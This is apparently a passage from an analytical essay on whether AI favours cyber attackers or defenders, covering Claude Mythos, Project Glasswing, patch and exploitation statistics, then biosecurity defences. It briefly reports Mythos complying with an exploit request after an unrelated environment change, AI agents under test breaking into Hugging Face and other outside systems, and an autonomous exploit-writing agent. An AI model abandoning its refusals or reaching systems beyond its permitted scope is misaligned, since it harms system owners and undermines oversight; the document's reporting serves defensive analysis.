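Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated in May 2026 that organisations had three to five months before attacks using AI became normal, according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. A few months could protect most people whose software updates itself, but not the power stations and waterworks that leave flaws unrepaired for years.

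Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Firefox's developers publish some changes to the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such changes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For those flaws, the relevant head start was the time between publishing the change and delivering it to users, regardless of how far ahead the best closed model was.

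The same month, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites. In *The Hackening*, the blogger thezvi quotes a member of a security team that had heard only that something was coming in PHP. The team found the same problem that night by giving a leading AI model a simple instruction to look for bad flaws. Amazon reported that attackers were exploiting the problem four days before the official announcement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* recounts that the internet company Cloudflare detected millions of attempted attacks after the announcement.

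Even so, a society can survive attackers exploiting a flaw before defenders repair it. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that whoever exploits the Firefox flaw must also get people to visit a harmful website. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He noted that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed. After the October attacks, he largely stood by this view but was nervous, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repair.

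### Giving defenders access first

Some developers try to use the head start by giving defenders a new system before the public gets it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it generally, because it could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic committed $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations, and promised to report on progress after 90 days. The participants used the model to find and repair flaws in widely used programs.

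OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders more capable models and monitors their use more closely. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and the company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

Vetting users matters because a model's refusals are unreliable. Cloudflare found that Mythos refused a request for a working attack on live systems, then complied after an unrelated change to its environment. But a developer can vet only the users of its own system. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

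Organisations outside the programme benefit when somebody repairs software they also use, but a hospital with its own outdated system gains little from a flaw repaired in a browser. Capable actors can also waste their head start. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that disputes in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations in June, while the government was still debating how Anthropic should release its next models.

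### Choosing which technology comes first

Staged access is a way to prepare for a dangerous ability, on the assumption that it will arrive. A more ambitious idea is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed in 2002 slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger, an approach now called *differential technology development*.

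Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the idea in 2022 and distinguished three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies, such as a lock on a machine that could print the DNA of a virus, make a risky technology less dangerous. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from the harm it could do. Substitutes, such as a way to study a disease without growing the live virus, provide the same benefit with less risk.

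The approach can work even if a dangerous technology is only delayed. If a weapon would arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 12, people would be exposed for two years. Delaying the weapon by one year and finishing the defence one year sooner would remove the gap. This partially answers people who say that every possible technology will be invented eventually, though it assumes that someone can tell in advance which technologies will be used for attack and which for defence.

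Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme in 2023 called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wanted faster progress on technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority to decide who deserves protection. These include sturdier infrastructure, defences against disease, secure software and tools for checking claims.

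In 2025 he considered what to do if dangerous AI arrived before these defences were ready. He suggested, among other things, building large-scale AI chips so that they would stop working without weekly approval from three international bodies. Governments could then cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. He wanted to hold this stronger measure in reserve in case making people legally liable for harm was not enough.

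Hendrycks and colleagues offer a simpler rule, which is to spread a technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. They would track advanced chips, guard the weights of powerful AI systems against theft, and encourage companies to block harmful uses.

The main difficulty is that many tools help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws may favour defence in a browser that updates every few weeks and offence in a water plant that never updates. Capable actors can give such a program to the owners of vulnerable systems first, as Glasswing tried to do. They can also spread protections that have little use in an attack, such as automatic updates. Neither measure helps much once the weights of a general-purpose model are public, because users can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, as AISI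 notes.

### Bostrom's four remedies

Bostrom doubts that technology policy alone would be enough. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers four ways to make a civilisation safe from an invention that would otherwise destroy it:

1. Restrict the development of technology.
2. Reduce the range of human motives, so that nobody wants to use it destructively.
3. Create preventive policing good enough to stop anyone who tries.
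4. Create global governance strong enough to make states cooperate.

He thinks a general halt to invention is neither realistic nor desirable, but that slowing particular technologies may help. He considers changing people's motives even less promising, since a few remaining attackers could still cause a disaster. He therefore sees policing and governance as the two remedies that could protect against a broad range of dangers. Policing would stop individual attackers, and governance would keep states from starting a ruinous war or leaving others to deal with a shared danger.

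Bostrom's illustration of preventive policing is deliberately disturbing. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of forbidden activity, and human officers step in when it finds any. This would counter the attacker's advantage of working unseen, but Bostrom acknowledges that it could also help a despotic government suppress rebellion or a majority impose its views on everyone. A world government could also become a single point of failure. If such a system cut the yearly risk of ruin from 1% to 0.1% but brought a 1% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, most people would consider it a bad trade.

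One compromise is to build a surveillance system but switch it on only if a dangerous technology appears. Bostrom recognises that this is dangerous too, because somebody else might switch it on. Pilz and colleagues find a milder form of the problem in AI defences, which might have to monitor people's private messages to protect them from manipulation, or act without human approval to protect networks.

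### Who pays, and who gets access

Even defences that nobody objects to can lack money when those who benefit leave the work to others. In *Black October*, Sundararajan says that volunteers did much of the repair work on PHP and that the first update didn't cover older versions.

Companies with a lot at stake pay for some shared protection. OpenAI, through one of its projects, led the team that developed the PHP fixes, and Anthropic made donations under Glasswing. But this protection depends on what those companies choose to fund. Pilz and colleagues expect that governments may have to commission defences themselves, which would at least spread the cost among everyone who benefits.

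Restricting access creates a different problem by letting a few companies and governments decide who gets the best defences. IBM's podcast *Security Intelligence* mentions reports that the French company Mistral was building its own security model because Europe lacked access to Mythos. AISI acknowledges that open-weight models let users keep their data private and rely on a system that no provider can withdraw.

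Clem Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, argues for openness from experience. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Delangue says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI safety, says this is overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

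The strongest argument for restriction is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can never recall the copies of a published one. But restriction can concentrate power, which can also be hard to take back, so it is not automatically the cautious choice. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose publishing the weights of the most dangerous systems, but they also oppose a single national project to control advanced AI, because rivals would probably try to sabotage it. They want several powerful states to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. This would spread power among governments but leave most people dependent on them.

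A fixed delay before publication might preserve many of the benefits of openness. If every developer waited a year after the first closed system gained a dangerous ability, 1.6% of the quick updaters in the earlier example would still be exposed when the weights became public, compared with 25% after four months. But a single developer that published early would end the delay for everyone. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary system for reviewing models so far does not cover open ones.

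## The evidence from software security

Software security is the best recent test of these arguments, because in 2026 AI made both attackers and defenders much better at finding flaws. The strongest models can also carry out attacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

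To make a flaw harmless, defenders have to find it, confirm it is real, write a patch, release it and install it on every affected machine. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working attack before the patch is installed. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than the later steps, so a large number of discoveries doesn't by itself show that defenders are winning.

### Finding the flaws

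Firefox 150, which Mozilla released in April 2026, repaired 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. An older Anthropic model had led to only 22 repairs in Firefox 148. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the developers conclude that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". (Despite the title, the 271 flaws were not zero-days in the sense used here, since nobody has shown that attackers knew about them.)

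Mozilla argues that attackers had an advantage because automated tests used to miss many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could pay experts to search for months until they found one, but no developer could afford to have experts read all of its code that thoroughly. If a model can find any flaw an expert can, the developer can search the whole program cheaply, and the attacker's advantage shrinks.

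Mozilla says it has seen no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos can't. It has also seen none that an elite researcher would have missed, so it doubts later models will uncover entirely new kinds. It concludes that the defects are finite, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and that defenders can eventually find them all.

If Mozilla is right, the number of flaws left to repair should eventually fall. Firefox 160, released in November, repaired almost 100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). That is fewer than the 271 repaired in the earlier release, but two releases are too few to show a trend, and Mozilla may not have searched equally hard before each.

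Developers also keep adding code. Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of it, programs could become too complex for people to understand, and flaws might multiply faster than anyone can find them. AI products add more software to protect. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's analysts counted over 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026.

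The number of flaws Microsoft fixes has risen even more sharply. Its November update fixed 1,093, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and its total for the year passed 5,100. IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a November total of 1,235, which includes 142 flaws in the Edge browser. The report's monthly figures rise from 137 in May to 622 in July and 1,411 in October. Microsoft credits AI with finding so many.

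These totals show how many flaws defenders have repaired, but not how many remain. If Microsoft's programs had contained 20,000 flaws in January, 5,100 repairs would have removed about a quarter of them. If they had contained a million, like the program in Anderson's example, the repairs would have removed about 0.5% and barely affected attackers.

The flaws that AI finds seem worth fixing. Google's analysts estimate that half of them would let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, compared with 26% of flaws found in other ways. The difference may arise because defenders often point their AI tools at the most sensitive code.

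### Checking and repairing them

The clearest record of the next steps comes from Anthropic, which uses its own models to search open-source programs alongside its Glasswing partners' work. Anyone can read the code of such programs, and volunteers often maintain them. The table gives the totals Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard on 2 November.

| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| AI models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
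| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers repaired it | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review and may include false alarms, so the rows don't show successive stages of a single process. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports had passed through them. Some of the other confirmed findings repeat flaws that somebody had already reported, but Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many others.

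AI finds software flaws far faster than people check them. When Anthropic used an earlier model on Firefox, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser while Anthropic's researchers were checking and submitting the first flaw.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher, counting only 217 repairs among the 37,966 findings. Neither company is a neutral observer, since VulnCheck sells security data and Anthropic sells the models.

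The figure of 217 repairs comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists only 7,349 of the findings. The dashboard's figure of 629 is almost three times as high. VulnCheck noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 repairs and the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the latest count.

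Dividing the repairs by 37,966 is also misleading, since maintainers can't repair a flaw before they know about it. They had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about 12%.

Neither the ledger nor the dashboard covers repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own code. By May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had repaired, but Mozilla alone had made 271 repairs, more than the 217 in the ledger.

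Companies also seem to repair their own code faster than volunteers do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model to repair over 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, volunteers and other open-source maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reporting.

In May, Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually have before a flaw becomes public. That is a less convincing explanation for the low number of repairs in November, although many of the reports are recent. The dashboard's count of repairs has risen by 208 since September, or about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 open reports. Anthropic's models have flagged nearly 12,000 more possible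 flaws since September. In Cosandal and colleagues' terms, these defenders would do better to move effort from discovery to repair.

Unchecked reports can make the shortage worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, 19 described no security flaw, six described minor flaws and nine still awaited a decision. This is far below the 94% that outside firms confirmed, though one program is a small sample.

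Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. He was more sceptical after Anthropic's May report. In a later post on the same blog, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to understand why.

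### When someone else finds the same flaw

A flaw that defenders have found but not repaired is harmless only until an attacker finds it too. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year, a rate low enough that defenders had little reason to rush repairs.

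AI may have considerably raised the rate at which different researchers find the same flaw. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, say they have "seen a number of cases" in which a different researcher independently found a flaw that AI had already identified, so they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up (Hackaday, 2026). VulnCheck describes a similar case in which the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

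These anecdotes are not enough to calculate a new yearly rate. The ledger now marks over 1,600 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that match another of Anthropic's own. The number therefore shows that Anthropic's models often report the same flaw twice. VulnCheck uses it to suggest that other people are finding these flaws first, but it doesn't show that.

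More frequent rediscovery hurts defenders who repair slowly. If the 4,458 open reports all describe real flaws and stay open for another 90 days, outsiders will find about 64 of those flaws at a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, or about 700 at 50% a year.

Rediscovery helps defenders who repair quickly, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. It also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. An intelligence agency that hoards flaws will still have half of them to itself after about 12 years if outsiders find 5.7% a year, but after only one year if they find 50% a year.

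The overlap between independent searches can also help estimate how many flaws remain. If two people search independently and find 100 flaws each, 50 of them the same, each has probably found about half of the total, so there are about 200. If they have only five in common, there are about 2,000. Frequent rediscovery would support Mozilla's belief that defenders can find nearly everything. However, similar AI models probably notice the same flaws first, which would make the total look smaller than it is.

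### Between the repair and the user

As the Firefox example showed, publishing a repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that security researchers call a flaw an "n-day" when a repair is public but some users have not yet installed it. Finding an n-day takes much less searching than finding a zero-day, but until recently it was still slow, skilled work.

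In November 2026 Google reported that at least one attacker had automated the whole process. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system that compared versions of popular web applications, looked for the flaw behind each repair, then wrote and launched an attack without human help. The system's server also held stolen data, though this doesn't show how often the system succeeded by itself.

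Google's analysts say that attackers' current AI tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, which fits Bejtlich's argument about noisy intruders. The analysts expect later tools to be stealthier. AI has also made it easier to produce attacks that don't work. After the PHP repairs in October, hundreds of these appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

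Even before this, attackers could act within days. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups did so within a week.

The table shows how much difference it makes to two groups of users whether an attack comes 30 days or four days after a repair. In each group, a constant share of the users still exposed installs the repair each day.

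| Time for half of the group to install the repair | Still exposed after 30 days | Still exposed after 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1% | 40% |
| 90 days | 79% | 97% |

Faster attacks make the biggest difference to people who used to update in time, because most of those who update slowly were already exposed. Ninety days is a realistic patching time for many organisations. *Infosecurity Magazine* reports that the credit rating agency Moody's found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

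Slow organisations rely on old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. They have survived partly because few attackers bothered with them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (August 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organisations" and accepts that their neglect of security may have been a reasonable gamble. But it argues that AI makes each extra attack cheaper, so more attackers will find small targets worth the trouble.

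Suppose an update has a 1% chance of stopping a company's work, which would cost $100,000, and a month of testing would cut that chance to 0.1%. Testing then saves an expected $900. If a break-in would cost $1 million, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a break-in during that month is below 0.09%. If automated attacks raise that chance to 0.5%, the company loses an expected $5,000 to save $900, so a policy that made sense for years can become a bad one even if nothing changes inside the company.

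### Why defenders cannot automate as freely

Dave Chismon, the chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders can't yet use AI to automate defence as freely as attackers use it to automate attacks. The journalist Alexander Martin sets out Chismon's reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

Attackers know when they have succeeded, because they get in or their malware sends back a signal. AI tools do well when they get clear feedback like this. Defenders often have no equivalent, since a quiet day may mean they stopped an attack, missed one or never faced one.

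Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may do the attacker almost no harm, but defenders work on systems that people are using, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for the result.

The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 shows that his concern is realistic, but his argument is stronger for installing repairs than for developing them. A developer who repairs a browser can check whether the known attack still works and run thousands of tests on a copy that nobody depends on. These checks give an AI tool feedback about as clear as attackers get. Someone who installs the repair in a working hospital can't test it as freely, because people depend on the computers there.

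Chismon suggests that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports. For riskier uses, the NCSC asks defenders to consider how far an automated action would reach, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and whether they can predict and reverse the effects. The agency is building its own automated defence for government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says that making automated actions safe is still an unsolved problem.

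Mistakes matter less to attackers than to defenders, and the difference is even greater for a destructive group. Unlike spies and extortionists, such a group has no reason to avoid breaking the computers it enters, so it can use a tool that often breaks them.

### Whether attacks have increased

About 95,000 newly reported flaws received catalogue numbers in 2026 up to early November. Over the same period, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added only 217 to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited, Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security. (The match with VulnCheck's 217 repairs is a coincidence.) Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the year's additions by October included just 26 flaws in Microsoft's products.

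The small proportion is less reassuring than it looks, because it falls whenever defenders discover more flaws, even if attackers do as much harm as before. An attacker who already has one good way in also doesn't need the rest of the 95,000 flaws.

VulnCheck uses a similar proportion to argue that Anthropic's discoveries are not very dangerous. It credited Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers found them.

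The number of flaws that attackers exploit is more informative, and it has risen. Google's analysts counted 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. The number that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 to 75 over the same periods.

Zero-days appear to account for less than half of the increase. Their monthly average rose from 8 to 11. If Google's totals include zero-days, the monthly average for flaws that were already public rose from about 2.6 to about 6.6. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, which would explain this pattern.

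In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offers two explanations for the slower rise in zero-days. AI may not yet be good enough to find many important ones or, less likely in his view, attackers may be finding them and keeping them secret. The zero-day count for August was 22, twice the 2026 monthly average, which would be about nine without August. The August increase could be chance or the start of a larger rise.

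None of these figures counts successful attacks. A flaw adds one to the total whether attackers use it against one victim or 10,000. In September, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in repairs. CyberScoop quoted Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, who had seen no matching spike in active exploits "yet".

The November reports are more worrying. The FBI warned that attackers had been using an AI hacking tool called ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. But the warning doesn't show how many of these attacks succeeded or how many would have happened anyway. The evidence as a whole suggests that attackers are exploiting more flaws, but the effect on the number of successful break-ins is still unclear.

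Many break-ins don't depend on newly found flaws. When AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests in 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Repairing every flaw in Firefox or Windows would not have stopped those break-ins.

The records also contain little about attackers who want only to destroy. One of the few recent cases of sabotage is a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration in France in October, which the French government blames on Iran's Revolutionary Guard. France's foreign minister called it the first large-scale cyberattack of this kind on French territory. But the Revolutionary Guard is part of a state, with resources and reasons for restraint that a small group would lack.

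Defenders may even neglect some flaws that a destructive group would want. The security company Bitdefender discovered that a malformed app could make an Android phone crash repeatedly until its owner erased everything on it. According to Hackaday, Google decided this was not a security issue and passed it to another team. A thief gains little from a phone that doesn't work, but a destructive group could achieve its aim by disabling phones.

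### Well-maintained software and everything else

Defenders have done best where one organisation controls every step. A company that runs an online service can find a flaw, repair it and install the repair on its own computers without users doing anything. Google's analysts note that cloud companies often do this without publishing a record, so public statistics omit some of the defenders' successes. Browser developers are nearly as well placed because they can deliver updates automatically.

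Open-source components are harder to protect because each fix has to reach every product that contains them. One November update to Microsoft's version of Linux fixed more than 470 flaws in its open-source packages. A smaller company using the same packages would have to collect and test those fixes itself or wait for a supplier to do so.

A flaw in OpenSSH that November shows both the danger and the value of variety in software. Attackers soon exploited it, and CISA gave federal agencies only three days to install the fix. But the flaw affected only certain combinations of software, and the most popular versions of Linux were safe. The victims were mainly users of a smaller version called Alpine. Some may not have known they were using Alpine, because ready-made software packages often contain it.

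Goettl estimates that roughly four in ten of the year's exploited flaws are in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where regular updates can close them quickly. Another 44% are in tools for managing computers remotely and in "edge devices", the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet. Outsiders can reach these systems, which often have wide access to the rest of the network. An organisation can therefore update every laptop promptly and still leave attackers a way in.

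Some equipment will never get a fix because its maker no longer supports it. Makers can extend support when enough customers demand it. Microsoft planned to stop free security updates for Windows 10 in October 2025 but has extended them until October 2027. The owner of an old industrial controller usually has less influence over its maker and may have to disconnect or replace the device.

Organisations that can't install thousands of patches at once can first fix the few flaws that attackers are already using. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommends starting with the 26 Microsoft flaws on CISA's list, and Google's analysts give similar advice. This works well against criminals and spies, because everyone else can learn from the attacks on their first victims. It would help much less against a destructive group that kept a flaw secret and used it against all its targets on the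 same day.

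## The evidence from biology

A software company can install a repair on millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine has to pass trials, factories have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to deliver them, all while the disease spreads. This is why many people regard biology as the hardest case for defence. Pilz and colleagues, for example, name biotechnology as a field that particularly favours attackers.

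The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research that the UK government published in February, also considers that offence currently has the advantage in biology. It relies on *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and three co-authors wrote for the RAND Corporation in 2025. As the study's subtitle indicates, its method is to identify and describe "high-level asymmetries", or broad differences between the two sides. The result is a qualitative judgement and not a measurement. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the five differences:

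1. **Speed.** A pathogen multiplies while defenders are still developing and distributing a treatment.
2. **Cost.** Producing something dangerous costs far less than making billions of vaccine doses.
3. **Range of threats.** An attacker needs only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
4. **Failure.** Attackers can fail and try again, but defenders can't afford to miss a single pandemic.
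5. **Resources.** Defenders have more money and better laboratories, and they can work openly.

The first four factors favour attackers and the last favours defenders, but the tally is a poor predictor of who would win. The range of threats matters a great deal for vaccines, which usually work against one disease, but hardly at all for air filters. Attackers who fail also risk arrest before they can try again.

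If attackers start with an advantage, tools that help both sides equally will not remove it. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange gives the example of AI that designs new proteins, which he thinks could improve vaccines and pathogens about equally. He would rather speed up tools with no use in an attack, such as methods for tracing an engineered germ to the laboratory that made it. These might deter a government, though probably not someone who doesn't fear capture. Moulange adds that a new tool protects nobody until vaccine developers use it, and he would like trials that measure how much AI helps them.

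### Growth against response time

If cases double every d days and a countermeasure takes T days to work, cases grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) before it takes effect. The table shows how quickly this factor rises.

| Days until a countermeasure works | Cases double every 4 days | Every 8 days | Every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,800-fold | 76-fold | 9-fold |
| 80 | 1 million-fold | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |
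| 100 | 33 million-fold | 5,800-fold | 76-fold |
| 326 | more than everyone alive | more than everyone alive | 1.4 million-fold |

Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, so the largest figures are only a warning that the countermeasure would come too late.

Suppose cases double every four days and a vaccine is due after 100 days. Having the vaccine 20 days sooner would reduce the total growth in cases before it arrives 32-fold. Slowing the outbreak so that cases double every eight days would reduce that growth 5,800-fold, the same as having the vaccine after 50 days. Slowing the spread therefore helps far more than a modestly faster vaccine, and it can start before anyone has identified the germ. If each case causes fewer than one new case on average, the outbreak shrinks and the vaccine is less urgent.

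The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic. aghuff notes in *The Defender's Advantage* that the first volunteer received a trial dose about 65 days after the sequence came out. Most of the remaining days went on trials, approval and manufacturing, so AI that designs vaccines faster would save little time unless these stages also sped up.

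The delay continued after approval. On 1 October 2021, ten months after Britain approved its first Covid-19 vaccine, more than half of the world's people had not had a dose.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days can come too late. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Esvelt (2022) points out that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe within 100 days of its first sequencing. He expects a deliberate release could spread faster. Omicron was unusually contagious, however, and a 100-day vaccine would have more time to help against slower diseases.

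A vaccine may be impossible for some diseases. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) mentions HIV, for which researchers had been seeking a vaccine for decades. Where a vaccine is possible, regulators can shorten its trials only so far, because it has to be safe for billions of healthy people. aghuff thinks a vaccine within 100 days could be decisive against a stable germ, but much less useful against one that changes faster than people can receive updated doses.

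### Smallpox and past attacks

Defenders have eradicated one human disease, smallpox. It still infected more than ten million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against it. Health workers looked for cases and vaccinated the people around them, so they didn't have to reach everyone. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The campaign was cheap, at about $300 million, and its benefits have lasted for decades.

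But smallpox was an unusually good target. A vaccine had existed since 1796, the disease infected only people, and its rash made cases easy to recognise. Nobody was trying to spread it or to defeat the vaccine. Its eradication shows what capable actors can achieve by cooperating for a decade, which has limited relevance to a 100-day race.

The record of deliberate attacks is more encouraging for defenders. Cross and Carus (2025) argue in *Frontiers in Political Science* that biological weapons have had limited military value, since few people have used them, and attract unusually strong disapproval. Esvelt agrees that a weapon that spreads indiscriminately is of little use to a state. But disapproval and indiscriminate spread might not deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

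Aum Shinrikyo was well funded, and a trained virologist started its biological weapons programme in 1990. The group attempted several biological attacks but is not known to have killed anyone with them. The nerve agent it used in 1995 was a chemical weapon. Its failure with biological weapons is good evidence that money and a scientific education are not enough to carry out a deadly biological attack.

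Other attackers succeeded on a small scale. In 1984 members of a religious movement deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning in an Oregon town, but nobody died. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who already had the skills that Aum lacked.

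None of these attacks set off an epidemic that spread from person to person, so the harm stayed roughly proportional to the amount of agent the attackers had made. We can learn a good deal from them about how hard biological attacks have been to carry out, but almost nothing about how well society would cope with a contagious one.

### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt expects the number of people able to start a pandemic to grow. In 2022 he estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the necessary laboratory skills, but said nobody had yet identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He also cites an estimate that a typical advance in biological techniques takes one year to reach other leading laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 years to reach people with few skills and resources. This head start is much longer than the few months in AI, but it is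 an average, and some techniques may spread faster.

He would use that time to build defences. To *delay* misuse, he proposes a treaty against research that identifies pandemic-capable viruses, and insurance requirements that would make laboratories pay for the risks they create. He also wants every company that makes DNA to screen its orders, which he estimates would cut unauthorised access more than 100-fold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for screening across the global supply chain.

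Screening needs regular updates. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, reports that researchers showed in late 2025 that most commercial screening programs could not keep up with AI design tools. Unlike a body, a screening program can be repaired within days. The commission also notes that no federal rule in the United States requires AI developers to check their models for biological risks before release.

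To *detect* an outbreak early, Esvelt would sequence the genetic material in wastewater every day and look for anything growing exponentially. Unlike ordinary tests for known germs, this method could find a new one, even before it made anyone visibly ill. He estimates that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global system could cost tens of millions. If cases double every four days, getting a warning 20 days earlier helps as much as getting a vaccine 20 days earlier.

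Deployed systems are still far from this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began testing aircraft wastewater with a pilot project in New York in 2022, but mainly to follow variants of a known virus. Wastewater testing can reveal a new germ only after enough people have caught it, and it helps only if somebody acts on the warning.

To *defend* people, Esvelt relies on physical measures that stop germs from reaching them. These measures come closer than vaccines to meeting Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions for saturation, because the same equipment can work against a whole class of threats, including unknown ones.

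### Respirators, clean air and ultraviolet light

A *respirator* is a mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. Esvelt favours powered versions, in which a small pump supplies clean air. Measles is among the most contagious diseases, and he estimates that someone sharing a small room with a patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units. A powered respirator in perfect condition would cut this to between one and six. He warns that such estimates are very imprecise, and people often wear masks badly or take them off.

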